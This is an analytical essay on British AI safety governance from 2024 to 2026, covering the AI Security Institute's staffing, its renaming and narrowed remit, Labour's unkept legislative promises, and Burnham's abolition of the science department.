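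Once ministers have made a decision, officials must not obstruct it by declining to act. Suppose a new minister decides that the institute should stop studying the effects of AI on society. Its staff can give the minister evidence for continuing before the decision is made. Afterwards they have to wind the work down, and an official who cannot accept that has to resign. They also cannot take the argument elsewhere, because they need a minister's permission to speak to the media and may not disclose official information without authority.

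Officials do have one formal check on ministers, which concerns spending. Each department has an accounting officer, usually the permanent secretary, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department uses its money. If a minister proposes spending that seems improper, irregular or poor value, the accounting officer must ask for a written direction before going ahead. A copy goes to the head of the National Audit Office, who normally alerts MPs on the Committee of Public Accounts. This might discourage a minister from paying heavy penalties to cancel a computing contract, but it would not stop one from giving AI safety a lower priority than other work.

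A policy can lose priority without anyone deciding against it. Officials can write to a minister about the institute, but they cannot make the minister argue for its budget with the Treasury, raise its findings in Cabinet or ask for a place in the legislative programme. A sympathetic special adviser cannot take the minister's place, because special advisers may not authorise spending or manage permanent civil servants.

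Officials are right to let an old government's priorities go. If the institute's staff fought to preserve them, the new ministers would have good reason to stop trusting the staff's evidence, and the institute needs that trust more than most bodies do because it exists to give ministers unwelcome evidence. Voters would also find that elections changed less than they had expected.

### Who appoints whom, and who has stayed

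The people who have shaped British AI safety policy have held several kinds of post, which differ in how easily a new government can remove the holder.

| Post | Who appoints | After a change of party | After a change of leader in the same party | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Prime minister | Leaves | Stays only if the new prime minister wishes | Kanishka Narayan |
| Special adviser | Minister, with the prime minister's approval | Contract ends by the day after polling | Can stay if the minister keeps the same office | None of those named here |
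| Expert adviser | Prime minister or another minister | Depends on the contract and the new minister | Same | Matt Clifford, Nitarshan Rajkumar, Jade Leung |
| Appointed chair | Ministers | Can stay unless ministers end the appointment | Same | Ian Hogarth |
| Permanent or fixed-term official | Department, on merit | Stays, or leaves when a fixed term ends | Same | Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the institute's directors |

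Hogarth has stayed at the top the longest. He was in charge under Sunak, stayed as chair under Starmer, and still held the post when Burnham took office. His position gave him more freedom than an ordinary official would have. On the day Burnham became prime minister, Hogarth publicly criticised the plan to abolish the department that funded the institute.

Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, also worked for both parties, advising Sunak and then Starmer on AI, but his work changed. In 2024 the new Labour government asked him to devise an AI strategy. *The UK's AI Policy Pivot* (2024), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, took his appointment as a sign that ministers wanted to concentrate on using AI in public services. Keeping an adviser preserves knowledge and contacts, but it does not mean the government still wants the same advice. Clifford was no longer an adviser when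 Burnham arrived.

AEI reports that Labour fired Rajkumar, whom it describes as a co-founder of the institute, as a senior policy adviser in the summer of 2024. The commentary gives no reason, but lists his removal beside cancelled computing projects as evidence of a retreat from safety. That inference is weak, because new ministers often replace advisers they did not choose, and the same government kept Hogarth. Still, the institute had begun less than a year and a half earlier, and few people in government can have known its origins as well as Rajkumar did.

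Leung played a leading role in setting up the institute and helped build its research teams. By 2026 she was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, so she could take a technical finding from the institute directly to the prime minister. In September 2026 she gave up both full-time jobs at once, which showed the weakness of relying on one person. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gave personal circumstances as the reason, so her decision should not count as evidence that the July reorganisation drove people out.

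She kept a role in government as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to a separate AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Officials can still draw on her experience, but a vice-chair with other commitments cannot replace a full-time technical head. When the government announced the change on 23 September, it had not yet named a new adviser to the prime minister.

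Others besides Leung managed the institute day to day. In November 2026 de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham as its directors. If one of them left, the institute would still have an experienced director.

Narayan is the main link between Starmer's ministers and Burnham's. He is a former civil servant who became MP for Vale of Glamorgan in July 2024. Under Burnham he works across the Cabinet Office and the new business and science department, according to Raconteur. He already knew the institute from his time in DSIT, so its staff did not have to brief a newcomer. But he is the easiest person in the table to lose, because the prime minister can move him at any time.

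Clifford and Rajkumar both held advisory posts when the governing party changed, with opposite results. A person's formal status limits what a new government may do, and within those limits ministers choose whom they want.

### Whether reorganisations drive officials away

Some knowledge is lost when officials resign, without any political decision. If one in ten members of a team leaves each year, about 59% of the original members remain after a five-year Parliament. If better offers from AI companies raised that rate to one in five, only about 33% would remain. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave, whereas in practice the people with the most valuable skills may get the best offers. Even so, the example shows that ordinary resignations can remove more experience than an election does.

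Hogarth has warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, according to Raconteur. Times Higher Education quoted him as saying that such changes "basically distract departments for a year". Clifford also argued that they take up senior officials' time, and called the abolition of DSIT "a big mistake".

Present evidence better supports the claim that reorganisation distracts staff than the claim that it makes them leave. The Institute for Government has documented how long new departments take to settle down. There is a small sign of distraction at the AI Security Institute too, as its website still described it as part of DSIT four months after that department was due to disappear. The outdated page is harmless, but the same staff may also have to sort out contracts, security clearances and computer systems.

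The claim about departures needs different evidence. Hogarth and Clifford were predicting the effects of a decision the government had only just made, and Hogarth had an obvious interest in sparing his own organisation the disruption. The known departures do not settle whether the claim is true. Leung gave a personal reason for leaving. Antony Declercq, once the institute's head of institutional strategy, now leads research on frontier AI policy at RAND Europe, but his RAND profile does not include the date of his move or the reason for it. His old job was to work out how Britain might design institutions for AI security regulation, and the government will want that knowledge if it ever legislates. He may still be able to help from outside, but ministers can no longer direct his work.

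Counting resignations would help, but the count is hard to interpret for a small team. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the institute had 100 staff and normally lost 15 a year, or seven or eight every six months. If 12 left in the six months after a reorganisation, Hogarth would seem to be right, but chance alone would produce 12 or more departures in about 7% of six-month periods.

A better test would compare the institute's departure rate with its rate before July 2026 and with the rates of other teams that left DSIT at the same time. If only the institute lost more people than usual, pay at AI companies or dissatisfaction with its leaders would be a more plausible cause than the reorganisation. Exit interviews would help separate these explanations, especially if they recorded where people went and when they started looking for a new job.

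### Keeping knowledge in place

A manager at the institute can aim to ensure that a new minister can quickly find out what the institute does, and that the work can continue if any one person leaves. The manager cannot choose the next minister or lobby for a particular policy.

A leadership contest brings no access talks, so a manager needs to have a short brief ready before anyone knows that a change is coming. The brief covers the decisions due, the money committed and the agreements in force. It is best to keep ministers' opinions and officials' advice in a separate document, so that staff can show the brief to ministers of any party without breaching the rule on predecessors' papers.

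Appointments need similar planning. In 2024, the UK government advised departments to consider moving key stages of recruitment forward or back if an appointment would otherwise take effect close to an election, or to make an offer that the new government would have to confirm. Managers can also stagger fixed-term contracts so that several do not end in the same election year. They can't know the date of the next British election until the prime minister calls it, so staggering contracts is safer than trying to time each one.

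Relationships with developers are harder to hand over than documents, because a company may trust the particular researcher who handled its last model safely. Sending two people to every important meeting takes more staff time but gives the company a familiar contact if one of them resigns. Another option, suggested by Leung's move, is to offer a smaller role to people who can no longer work full time, so that their successors can still ask them questions.

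None of these measures closes a large gap in pay. A manager with a limited budget may do better to spend it on the few people whose knowledge nobody else has than on a small rise for everyone. However, colleagues may resent this, and some of the people chosen will leave anyway.

The early signs of loss are usually mundane:

- Acting heads run research teams for months because nobody has filled the posts.
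- Developers ask whom they should now contact, or send models later than they used to.
- New ministers ask for advice on questions their own party's ministers settled the year before, and nobody can find the earlier paper.
- Staff can run an old evaluation but can no longer explain why their predecessors designed it that way.
- Several people from one team resign within weeks and join the same employer.

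When a member of the team resigns, the manager should immediately ask the others about their plans. Colleagues who have worked together for years often leave soon after one another, and there may not be another chance to have them write down what they know.

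## The change of party in July 2024

Labour took office on 5 July 2024 having promised stricter rules on frontier AI than the Conservatives wanted. Over the next fourteen months, its ministers shelved two computing projects, published a plan for economic growth through AI and renamed the AI Safety Institute. Then Keir Starmer replaced his technology secretary. Commentators disagreed about whether Britain had changed its AI safety policy. Some treated early statements as firmer than they were, and some relied on reports that did not support their conclusions.

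### What Labour promised

Labour made its first pledge on 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, after Rishi Sunak had said he would not "rush" to regulate. Under the pledge, companies would have to report to the government before training any model above a certain capability level, and carry out safety tests with independent oversight, according to LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023).

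In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then shadow technology secretary, told the BBC that Labour would replace the voluntary code with a statutory one. He said the law would make developers "release all of the test data" and explain the purpose of their tests, according to Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing*. TIME reported that Kyle said in the same interview that the results would go to the government, so "release" may not have meant publication.

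His offer had become more modest by 12 June, three weeks before the election. *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety* (Davies, 2024) reports that he told an audience at London Tech Week that Labour would keep the AI Safety Institute but "put it on a statutory footing". He also promised a law that would make the leading AI developers "release their safety data". He said the law would cover standards already in the voluntary code, which Labour did not want to disrupt. In Davies' account he no longer mentioned reporting before training, so keeping every promise in this speech would still have meant doing less than Labour had offered in November.

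The Labour Party's manifesto, *Change* (2024), came out the same week. In it, Labour promised to "ensure the safe development and use of AI models" through "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The sentence, which Computer Weekly quoted in full, mentions neither the institute nor safety data.

On 17 July the King read out the new government's programme. On AI, the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" so that companies building the most capable models would have to meet certain rules (Prime Minister's Office, *The King's Speech 2024*, 2024).

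### How firmly each promise bound the government

No court would have enforced any of these promises. They differed in who made them, how precisely they described what the government would do, and how easily anyone could later show that ministers had broken them.

The manifesto contained the government's firmest commitment. Every Labour candidate stood on it, and a government either introduces "binding regulation" or does not. By convention, the House of Lords does not reject a bill that carries out a manifesto promise, so ministers could not easily blame the Lords if the government failed to legislate. The commitment's main weakness was that it had no date.

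The King's Speech comes second because its sentence on AI commits ministers only to "seek" legislation, which they could claim to be doing for years. It would normally come first, because a government in office writes it and presents it to Parliament. Ministers use firmer wording when they have decided to act, as in the sentence just before the one on AI, which says the government "will legislate to introduce a new deal for working people". The official text also names more than two dozen bills in square brackets, each after the passage it belongs to, but none after the sentence on AI.

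The law firm Taylor Wessing pointed out in *UK AI, data and cybersecurity legislation announced in King's Speech* (2024) that AI legislation was in the speech but not on the list of bills in the government's briefing notes. Cyber security legislation was on the list but not in the speech. Ministers later introduced a cyber security bill but not an AI bill, consistent with the list. Edwards and Bond noted in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* that neither document explained what an AI law would contain.

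An observer could have expected this from the day Labour took office, when the newsletter Transformer relayed Politico's reports that an AI bill was unlikely to be in the first King's Speech and that officials had already begun drafting one. The two reports are compatible, because officials draft bills in advance to give ministers the option of introducing them.

Kyle's two pledges bound the government least, because he made them in a speech as a shadow minister who might not have been given the job. The pledge on safety data was firmer, because a law requiring companies to hand over data would also have been "binding regulation" of the kind in the manifesto. Neither the manifesto sentence nor the King's Speech supported the pledge on a statutory institute, but Kyle repeated it in office. He told executives from Google, Microsoft, Apple and other companies that the AI bill would turn the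 institute into an "arm's length government body", according to Jackson (2025), in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*.

| Promise, from firmest to weakest | What would have kept it | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifesto: binding regulation of the leading developers | An Act of Parliament, or at least a bill | No bill |
| King's Speech: to "seek to establish" legislation | Almost any preparatory work | No bill, though ministers could say they were still seeking one |
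| Kyle: a law on safety data | A legal duty on developers to share it | Developers still shared data voluntarily |
| Kyle: a statutory institute | An Act setting out its duties or powers | Still a team inside a department, with no statute |

Starmer's government kept two other promises from Kyle's June speech, to retain the institute and to retain DSIT. Both were still in place when Starmer left office. As a shadow minister's spoken promises, these had no more formal weight than the other two, but keeping them required no bill or parliamentary time.

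A new government's early promise to leave something alone is fairly believable, even from a junior source, because it takes little effort to keep. Reform needs money, officials' time or a place in the legislative programme, and until ministers have committed one of these, even a manifesto promise is weak evidence that the reform will happen.

### The computing projects of August 2024

The new government's first large decision on AI was to shelve £1.3 billion of computing projects. BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* reports that £800 million of this was for an exascale supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, capable of a billion billion calculations a second. The other £500 million was for the AI Research Resource, a shared network of computers for AI researchers. The Conservatives had announced both projects less than a year earlier, and Edinburgh had already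 spent £31 million on a building for the supercomputer.

The parties disagreed about whether this was a cut. DSIT said the Conservatives had promised the money without ever putting it in the department's budget. Andrew Griffith, Kyle's Conservative shadow, replied that officials had expected the department to underspend that year. In November Kyle told a House of Lords committee that nobody could show him "a single piece of paper" from DSIT confirming the funding. "I did not cut anything," he said, as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024), because the programme "did not exist in the first place".

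Both accounts could be true, because an underspend in one year would not necessarily have covered £1.3 billion of projects lasting several years. Computer Weekly said the supercomputer was given £800 million in the 2023 Budget. If Kyle was right, Computer Weekly mistook an announcement for an allocation, which is easy to do when comparing a new government with its predecessor.

The supercomputer was meant for general scientific research. The university's examples of its uses included drug discovery, climate change, astrophysics and AI, but not AI safety. The AI Research Resource was directly connected to AI safety, because in 2023 ministers had promised the AI Safety Institute priority access to it. But according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, that promise came with an existing £300 million network, which included the Isambard-AI computer in Bristol.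 Labour kept this £300 million, which had already been distributed and would "continue as planned", according to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*.

The decision to shelve the funding is poor evidence that Labour was retreating from AI safety. The institute lost a possible share in a £500 million expansion but kept its access to the machines it had been promised. At most 38% of the shelved money had any clear link to safety research, and the institute would have been only one of the network's users.

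Labour later restored much of what it had shelved. In January 2025 it adopted a target of expanding the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030. That June the Treasury promised up to £750 million for a new supercomputer at Edinburgh, close to the original £800 million. This is consistent with Kyle's claim that he had objected to the lack of funding, not to the project. Counting the restored money as a gain for AI safety would be a mistake, as was counting the original decision as a loss.

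### The San Francisco office

In May 2024, two days before Sunak called the election, the AI Safety Institute announced plans for an office in San Francisco, where it could recruit from AI companies. Coulter reported for Reuters on 29 August that the new government was "considering scrapping" the office, citing one source close to DSIT. The office had been due to open that summer, with salaries estimated at more than $100,000.

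Eight days later AEI wrote that Labour "will no longer contribute significantly" to the office. Coulter had reported only that ministers were thinking about it, so his article does not support AEI's stronger claim. Without a record of a decision, the office should not count as evidence for either side of the argument.

The same anonymous source suggested a political motive for changing policy. "Labour always needs to somehow look different to the Tories," the source told Coulter, and reining in work on existential risks was an easy way to do so. This is the most direct evidence that someone close to the department saw a deliberate retreat. But it is one person's interpretation, and Kyle had promised only weeks earlier to give the institute more legal protection than the Conservatives had.

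### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

In January 2025 Starmer launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which drew heavily on recommendations by his adviser Matt Clifford. Its main proposals were to build more computing capacity in Britain, create a National Data Library, and set up "AI Growth Zones" for data centres. Ministers also wanted public services to use AI more, for example to reschedule hospital appointments and help teachers plan lessons.

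Buckley and Hüsch of the defence think tank RUSI judged the plan a "significant break with previous policy" because safety and security no longer featured prominently. In *Shifting the UK's AI Focus*, they also observed that the plan abolished none of Britain's safety efforts and confirmed the institute's importance. The government also promised to continue funding the institute, according to Assured (2025).

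The plan's lack of attention to safety is weaker evidence of a change in policy than it seems. Ministers had asked Clifford for a plan about opportunities, so most of it was bound to be about them. The 2023 paper that founded the institute had a different purpose, which makes the two documents hard to compare. Sunak's government had also wanted growth from AI, and two of the Frontier AI Taskforce's three original jobs had served that aim.

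Even so, the prime minister's attention had shifted. Sunak had personally backed a summit on safety, whereas Starmer backed a plan for growth and then did not attend the AI summit in Paris the following month. That is a change on the priority test, although it does not show what was happening inside the institute.

RUSI's judgement about security soon needed revising. A month after the plan came out, Kyle made national security the institute's stated purpose.

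### The renaming of February 2025

Kyle announced the new name, AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the risks the institute would concentrate on: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse of AI. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

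Officials called the announcement a "reset", but the same press release quoted Kyle as saying, "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change." Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told MPs in a written statement that the new name better reflected the institute's "essential remit and the priorities that they have always focused on". But in a letter the same day to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. The new instructions and new team meant that at least some of the institute's work was changing.

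The founding documents also contradict the word "always", at least on bias. At its launch in 2023 the institute was supposed to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to loss of control. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects for early evaluations, and suggested the institute might develop ways to detect bias in training data. So Kyle removed bias from the written remit while telling Parliament it had never been a priority.

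Freedom of speech, by contrast, was not on the 2023 list of evaluation priorities, so ruling it out did not remove any work that ministers had asked the institute to do.

Kyle's account is closer to what the institute had done in practice. AISI's first technical results, published in May 2024, covered models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities, their ability to act as agents, and the strength of their safeguards, but included no test for bias. The institute had taken AI's wider effects on society seriously enough to recruit Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead research on them, as it reported in early 2024. But bias was apparently a small part of its work, and much of what it lost in 2025 was probably work it had planned but not yet done.

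Kyle told Onwurah that his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to help organisations adopt AI responsibly. These schemes may well be useful, but they do not obviously replace government tests of frontier models for bias. The institute's written remit does exclude bias, and a critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* objected that ministers had "explicitly cut out" the issue and could leave a range of harms unaddressed.

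### What "security" means

Rachovitsa, who teaches human rights law at Nottingham, gives the strongest version of the argument that policy changed sharply. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, an article on the law blog Opinio Juris, she concludes that the institute and its American counterpart "now focus only on security risks". She defines AI security as protecting AI systems from external threats and malicious actors, and AI safety as covering the full range of intended and unintended risks.

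In 2023, ministers used "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from attack. Kyle used "security" to mean protecting the country and its citizens from serious threats, which covers much of what his predecessors had called safety. His examples included using a model to design a chemical weapon, which does not involve attacking the model. If he had used the 2023 definition, the renaming would have removed most of the institute's work.

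He also continued to address loss of control. In both documents he cited the warning in Yoshua Bengio's International AI Safety Report that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. Loss of control is a central concern of AI safety and falls outside Rachovitsa's narrow definition of security. Her claim that only security risks remain is therefore too strong, although she is right that the institute's list of subjects became shorter.

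She supports her argument with changes to the institute's public materials. "Societal impacts" became "societal resilience", and references to "unequal outcomes" and "harming individual welfare" disappeared. A change of wording proves little by itself, but the loss of "unequal outcomes" matches Kyle's announcement about bias, so each supports the other. The change from "impacts" to "resilience" is harder to interpret because it could mean less interest in the harm AI does to people or more interest in how society can withstand it.

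The AI Safety Institute's *About us* page had kept the founding aim to "minimise surprise". The AI Security Institute now aims to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". The new mission statement is less dramatic, but it does not confine the institute to national security.

### Work before and after the new name

By May 2024, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. It had begun testing models before release, made its Inspect toolkit public and published the interim version of Bengio's report. Its tests covered misuse, safeguards and loss of control, three of the four areas that ministers had named in 2023. Summerfield's team was starting on the fourth, effects on society.

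All four areas survived the renaming in some form. The institute's May 2025 research agenda had headings for cyber misuse, dangerous science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Rachovitsa thought the agenda left little room for the last two. In July 2025 the institute opened a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The fund is good evidence of continuity because it was new and because alignment has little to do with crime or terrorism.

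That summer, researchers from the institute and several universities also released a study of political persuasion that tested 19 AI models on about 77,000 people in Britain. The study shows that work on AI's effects on society had not stopped, but it is weaker evidence about the institute's remit after February 2025, because the researchers had started collecting data in 2024.

The institute continued to work with other countries too. Rachovitsa reports that it helped lead the second and third joint testing exercises of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in which the United States did not take part. Britain would probably have stayed away as well if it had simply been following Washington. It did join the United States in proposing a new name for the network, but the other members rejected the name.

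In September 2025 Starmer moved Kyle to the business department and made Liz Kendall technology secretary. The institute kept its new name but lost the minister who had promised to put it on a statutory footing. Kendall had stood on the same manifesto as Kyle, so she shared its promise of binding regulation, but she had not made his more specific pledges. A reshuffle can weaken a promise less visibly than an election does, because the new minister can leave a predecessor's pledges unfulfilled without breaking her own word.

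### The two readings compared

AEI wrote in September 2024 that Britain's AI strategy had "sharply turned". It was right about the new emphasis on using AI in public services, but it had little basis for concluding that safety work was in retreat. It cited the shelved computing money, the San Francisco office, Rajkumar's dismissal and the choice of Clifford to write a new strategy. Most of the computing money was not for safety, nobody had established that ministers had dropped the office, and Rajkumar's dismissal proves little by itself. Only Clifford's appointment was good evidence of the government's direction.

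Applied to the period from the election to Kendall's appointment, the seven tests give a mixed result.

| Test | A sharp turn? | No change? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | Yes | No | Growth replaced safety as the prime minister's main theme on AI |
| People | No | Mostly | Ian Hogarth and Jade Leung stayed, while Rajkumar left |
| Remit | In part | In part | Kyle removed bias and added a team on criminal misuse; the other main risks stayed |
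| Access to models | No | Probably | Developers still cooperated voluntarily |
| Money | No | Probably | The shelved funds were not the institute's, and ministers promised to keep funding it |
| Legal basis | No | Yes | No statute before the election or after it |
| Published work | No | Mostly | Research continued in all four areas, without a focus on bias |

There is little evidence on access. When Kyle announced the new name, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said his company would continue to work closely with the institute on evaluations. Anthropic signed a separate agreement with the government that same day. His statement shows goodwill from one developer but is not evidence about the others.

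The institute had no statutory basis in Sunak's last months, and it still had none under Labour. This fell short of Labour's own promises, so a critic can fairly accuse the party of abandoning its manifesto, even though a minister can correctly say that the institute's position is unchanged.

Kyle's reading does better than AEI's on most of the tests, including people, access and money, the three that determine whether the institute can work from day to day. But he claimed that neither the work nor the priorities had changed, and his own press release contradicts him on bias. RUSI came closest to the evidence available at the time because it separated the government's new emphasis from the fate of the institute, though its account would have missed the change of remit a month later.

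The change of party explains the move towards growth better than it explains the removal of bias from the remit. The move towards growth began within weeks of the election, when Labour ministers asked Clifford for a new strategy, so it can reasonably be attributed to them. The removal of bias came seven months later, shortly after Donald Trump returned to the White House. Jackson reported that the government denied it had refused to sign the Paris declaration in order to align with Washington. Kyle gave Onwurah other reasons for the renaming, including public expectations of such a body and the rapid growth over 18 months in AI abilities that matter for national security. A re-elected Conservative government would have faced the same president and test results, and might have narrowed the remit too.

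## The change of prime minister in July 2026

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026, while the governing party, its manifesto and its majority stayed the same. Within three days he had abolished DSIT, the department that had run British AI safety policy since 2023. By the end of November he had warned MPs of a "dangerous tipping point" in AI and promised to chair a Cabinet committee on it. The reorganisation could explain why AI rose up his agenda, but so could a run of alarming incidents that also began in July.

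### Where DSIT's work went

A prime minister who abolishes a department has to give its work to other ministers, who then answer to Parliament for it. If the old secretary of state held powers under an Act, the government has to transfer them by order. The AI Security Institute has no statutory powers, so moving it took little more than Burnham's decision. Staff normally move with their work, so a small policy is less likely to lose its own staff than other people it depends on, such as the secretary of state who argued for it in Cabinet and the neighbouring teams.

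The UK government's fact sheet of 22 July divided DSIT's work among three departments. The fact sheet does not name the research funder UKRI or the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies, but City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’: Burnham slammed over plans to dismantle tech department* reported where both would go.

| DSIT's work | New home |
|---|---|
| The AI Security Institute, AI strategy and the public sector's use of AI | Cabinet Office |
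| Science and innovation, including UKRI and the Sovereign AI Fund | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (the business department) |
| The Government Digital Service, telecoms and online safety | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (the culture department) |

Some of DSIT's smaller responsibilities are hard to trace. When Peter Kyle removed bias from the institute's remit in 2025, he told MPs that DSIT would deal with it through other schemes. The fact sheet does not show which department took over those schemes. Nor does it mention the AI Research Resource, the computing network to which ministers had promised the institute priority access. Both presumably still sit somewhere in government, but an MP may have to ask three departments to find out where.

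The institute's place in government is also slightly unclear. Burnham created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which contains No 10, a second headquarters in Manchester called No 10 North, and the Cabinet Office teams that serve the prime minister directly. City AM reported that the institute would join this new office. The fact sheet describes the institute's move under the same heading as the new office, but says responsibility for the institute will go to the Cabinet Office, which continues in a smaller form.

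In *Burnham is right to create an Office of the Prime Minister*, a comment for the Institute for Government, Thomas urges Burnham to finish the reform by abolishing what remains of the Cabinet Office. If Burnham did so, and the AI Security Institute were in that remaining part, it would have to move a second time.

### The AI minister and the Taskforce

Kanishka Narayan's right to attend Cabinet was the most visible gain for AI policy in July, but *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) points out that he attends without being a full member. Under DSIT, a full member of the Cabinet had been responsible for AI, along with science, telecoms and much else. Narayan is more junior but spends most of his time on AI.

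He also has less departmental support. He works across the centre of government and the business department, while the culture department has the Government Digital Service and its AI incubator, a team that builds AI tools for the public sector. Ball doubted that Narayan would oversee much of this from day to day. The split is less serious for AI safety, because the institute and AI strategy stayed together.

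The new AI Taskforce sits in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It has little in common with the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023, which recruited the institute's first researchers. Its job, as described in July, is to drive the government's overall AI strategy and "unlock the opportunities it holds for growth, prosperity and public sector transformation". The description does not mention safety. A prime ministerial adviser on AI was supposed to support the Taskforce, but Jade Leung gave up that post in September and became the Taskforce's security adviser. Her new title suggests the Taskforce's work had by then broadened beyond the July description.

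### The argument over abolishing DSIT

Dunlop makes the fullest case against the abolition in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*. She accepts that DSIT started badly, with little influence over other departments and trouble absorbing the digital service, but says it had just recovered from the disruption caused by its creation and could consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's digital plans. She argues that if Burnham thought it too weak, he should have given it more backing.

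The trade bodies techUK and Startup Coalition objected before Burnham had confirmed the decision. They called it "the wrong change at the wrong time" and said it would slow work on the institute, according to City AM. Matt Clifford and Ian Hogarth also opposed it, mainly because it would take up officials' time. One peer warned in the Lords that "12 months is an eternity in AI".

Companies have their own interest in dealing with a single department. The technology consultant Rachel Coldicutt told Ball that people in tech policy would suddenly have to speak to three times as many officials. The extra work would burden lobbyists and researchers, but it would affect an institute that deals mainly with a handful of AI developers much less.

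Ministers defended the change mainly on economic grounds. Baroness Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, said in a written statement that technology and innovation were "not separate sectors of our economy" and so belonged throughout government. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said that combining research with business and trade would help turn British inventions into products. Baroness Anderson, a Cabinet Office minister, told peers that the new structure would be more coherent and agile. In these remarks, none of the three explained why the change would benefit AI safety in particular.

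For safety policy, a better argument for a stronger centre is that it could act on what the institute finds. A test showing that a model can help someone make a weapon concerns several departments, and only the prime minister can make them all respond. The Institute for Government had wanted a stronger centre for years. Shortly before Burnham took office, Pope and Keenan argued in *Andy Burnham must sort out the centre of government on day one* that No 10 was too weak to set a strategy and so left the Treasury to set one by default. Thomas later welcomed the new office.

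The think tank's support for the new office is consistent with Dunlop's criticism, because Burnham could have created the office and kept DSIT. Thomas also recommends that the centre do only what nobody else can. Only the centre can make departments respond to a warning from the institute. But a department can probably run a laboratory of more than a hundred technical experts, since the institute had done its testing from DSIT for almost three years.

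Both sides cite the Government Digital Service, which has been in the Cabinet Office before. Ball recalls that its early success after 2011 relied on the Cabinet Office's power to make reluctant departments cooperate. Dunlop says it later struggled to achieve digital transformation from the same department. Both accounts can be true if being in the Cabinet Office helped only while senior ministers were willing to use their authority. The digital service had to change how other departments worked, whereas the institute mostly needs companies to share their models. The digital service's history is therefore a better guide to the Cabinet Office's new job of spreading AI through the civil service than to the institute's future.

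Burnham may not have been thinking about AI safety. City AM's sources said the decision came from the Cabinet Office, and Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, attributed it to the cabinet secretary. Johnson said officials at the centre of government had resented losing the digital service to DSIT in 2024. This explanation fits only part of what happened, because the digital service moved to the culture department in July rather than back to the centre.

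### What the reorganisation costs

According to Pope and Keenan, past reorganisations have cost from £15 million, for the former energy department, to £175 million, for the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). These figures leave out lost productivity and lower morale. Dunlop includes lost productivity, new IT and the cost of aligning officials' salaries, and says the total can reach hundreds of millions of pounds. None of these figures is an estimate for DSIT, and most of the cost of reorganising it would fall on parts of the department much larger than the institute.

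Time is a greater concern for the institute. Pope and Keenan write that a reorganised department needs at least months to settle, and that the Foreign Office, which merged with the aid department in 2020, was still far from recovering. Burnham had about 37 months before the latest possible election. If his new arrangements took two years to settle, as one official said the 2016 business department did, they would work properly for only about the last 13 months.

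Delay also does more harm in a fast-moving subject. The AI Security Institute tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that this length had been doubling every eight months, but that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. If the length doubled every five months, the tasks models can complete would be about 50% longer after a three-month distraction (2 to the power of 3/5) and more than five times as long after the peer's 12 months.

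There is little evidence that the institute lost as much time as one consultant expected. The consultant, who works closely with the government, told Ball in July that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October, but the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in early September. There is a small sign of delay in a complaint that the Business and Trade Committee (2026) made on 7 September to Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors. The committee had asked in July to meet the institute, and nobody had confirmed the request until that week. The reorganisation may have been responsible, but slow replies over the summer are not unusual in Whitehall.

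### The policy's priority from July to October

Before Burnham took office, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that Burnham and his team were not ignoring AI but did not see it as a priority in itself. In his first week, Burnham named his priorities as the cost of living, the devolution of power to the regions and the funding of social care. Ball considered the scrapping of a planned digital identity system to be his most conspicuous decision on technology.

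Some observers nevertheless took Narayan's promotion as proof that AI was a priority. Fortune (2026) quoted Berger, who wants governments to treat superintelligent AI as a security threat, as calling it "significant" that the new prime minister had prioritised the area. In December, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) cited the Financial Times' view that AI had been "largely peripheral" in July. That view fits the evidence better, because although the minister's rank had risen, the prime minister was spending his time and money on other things.

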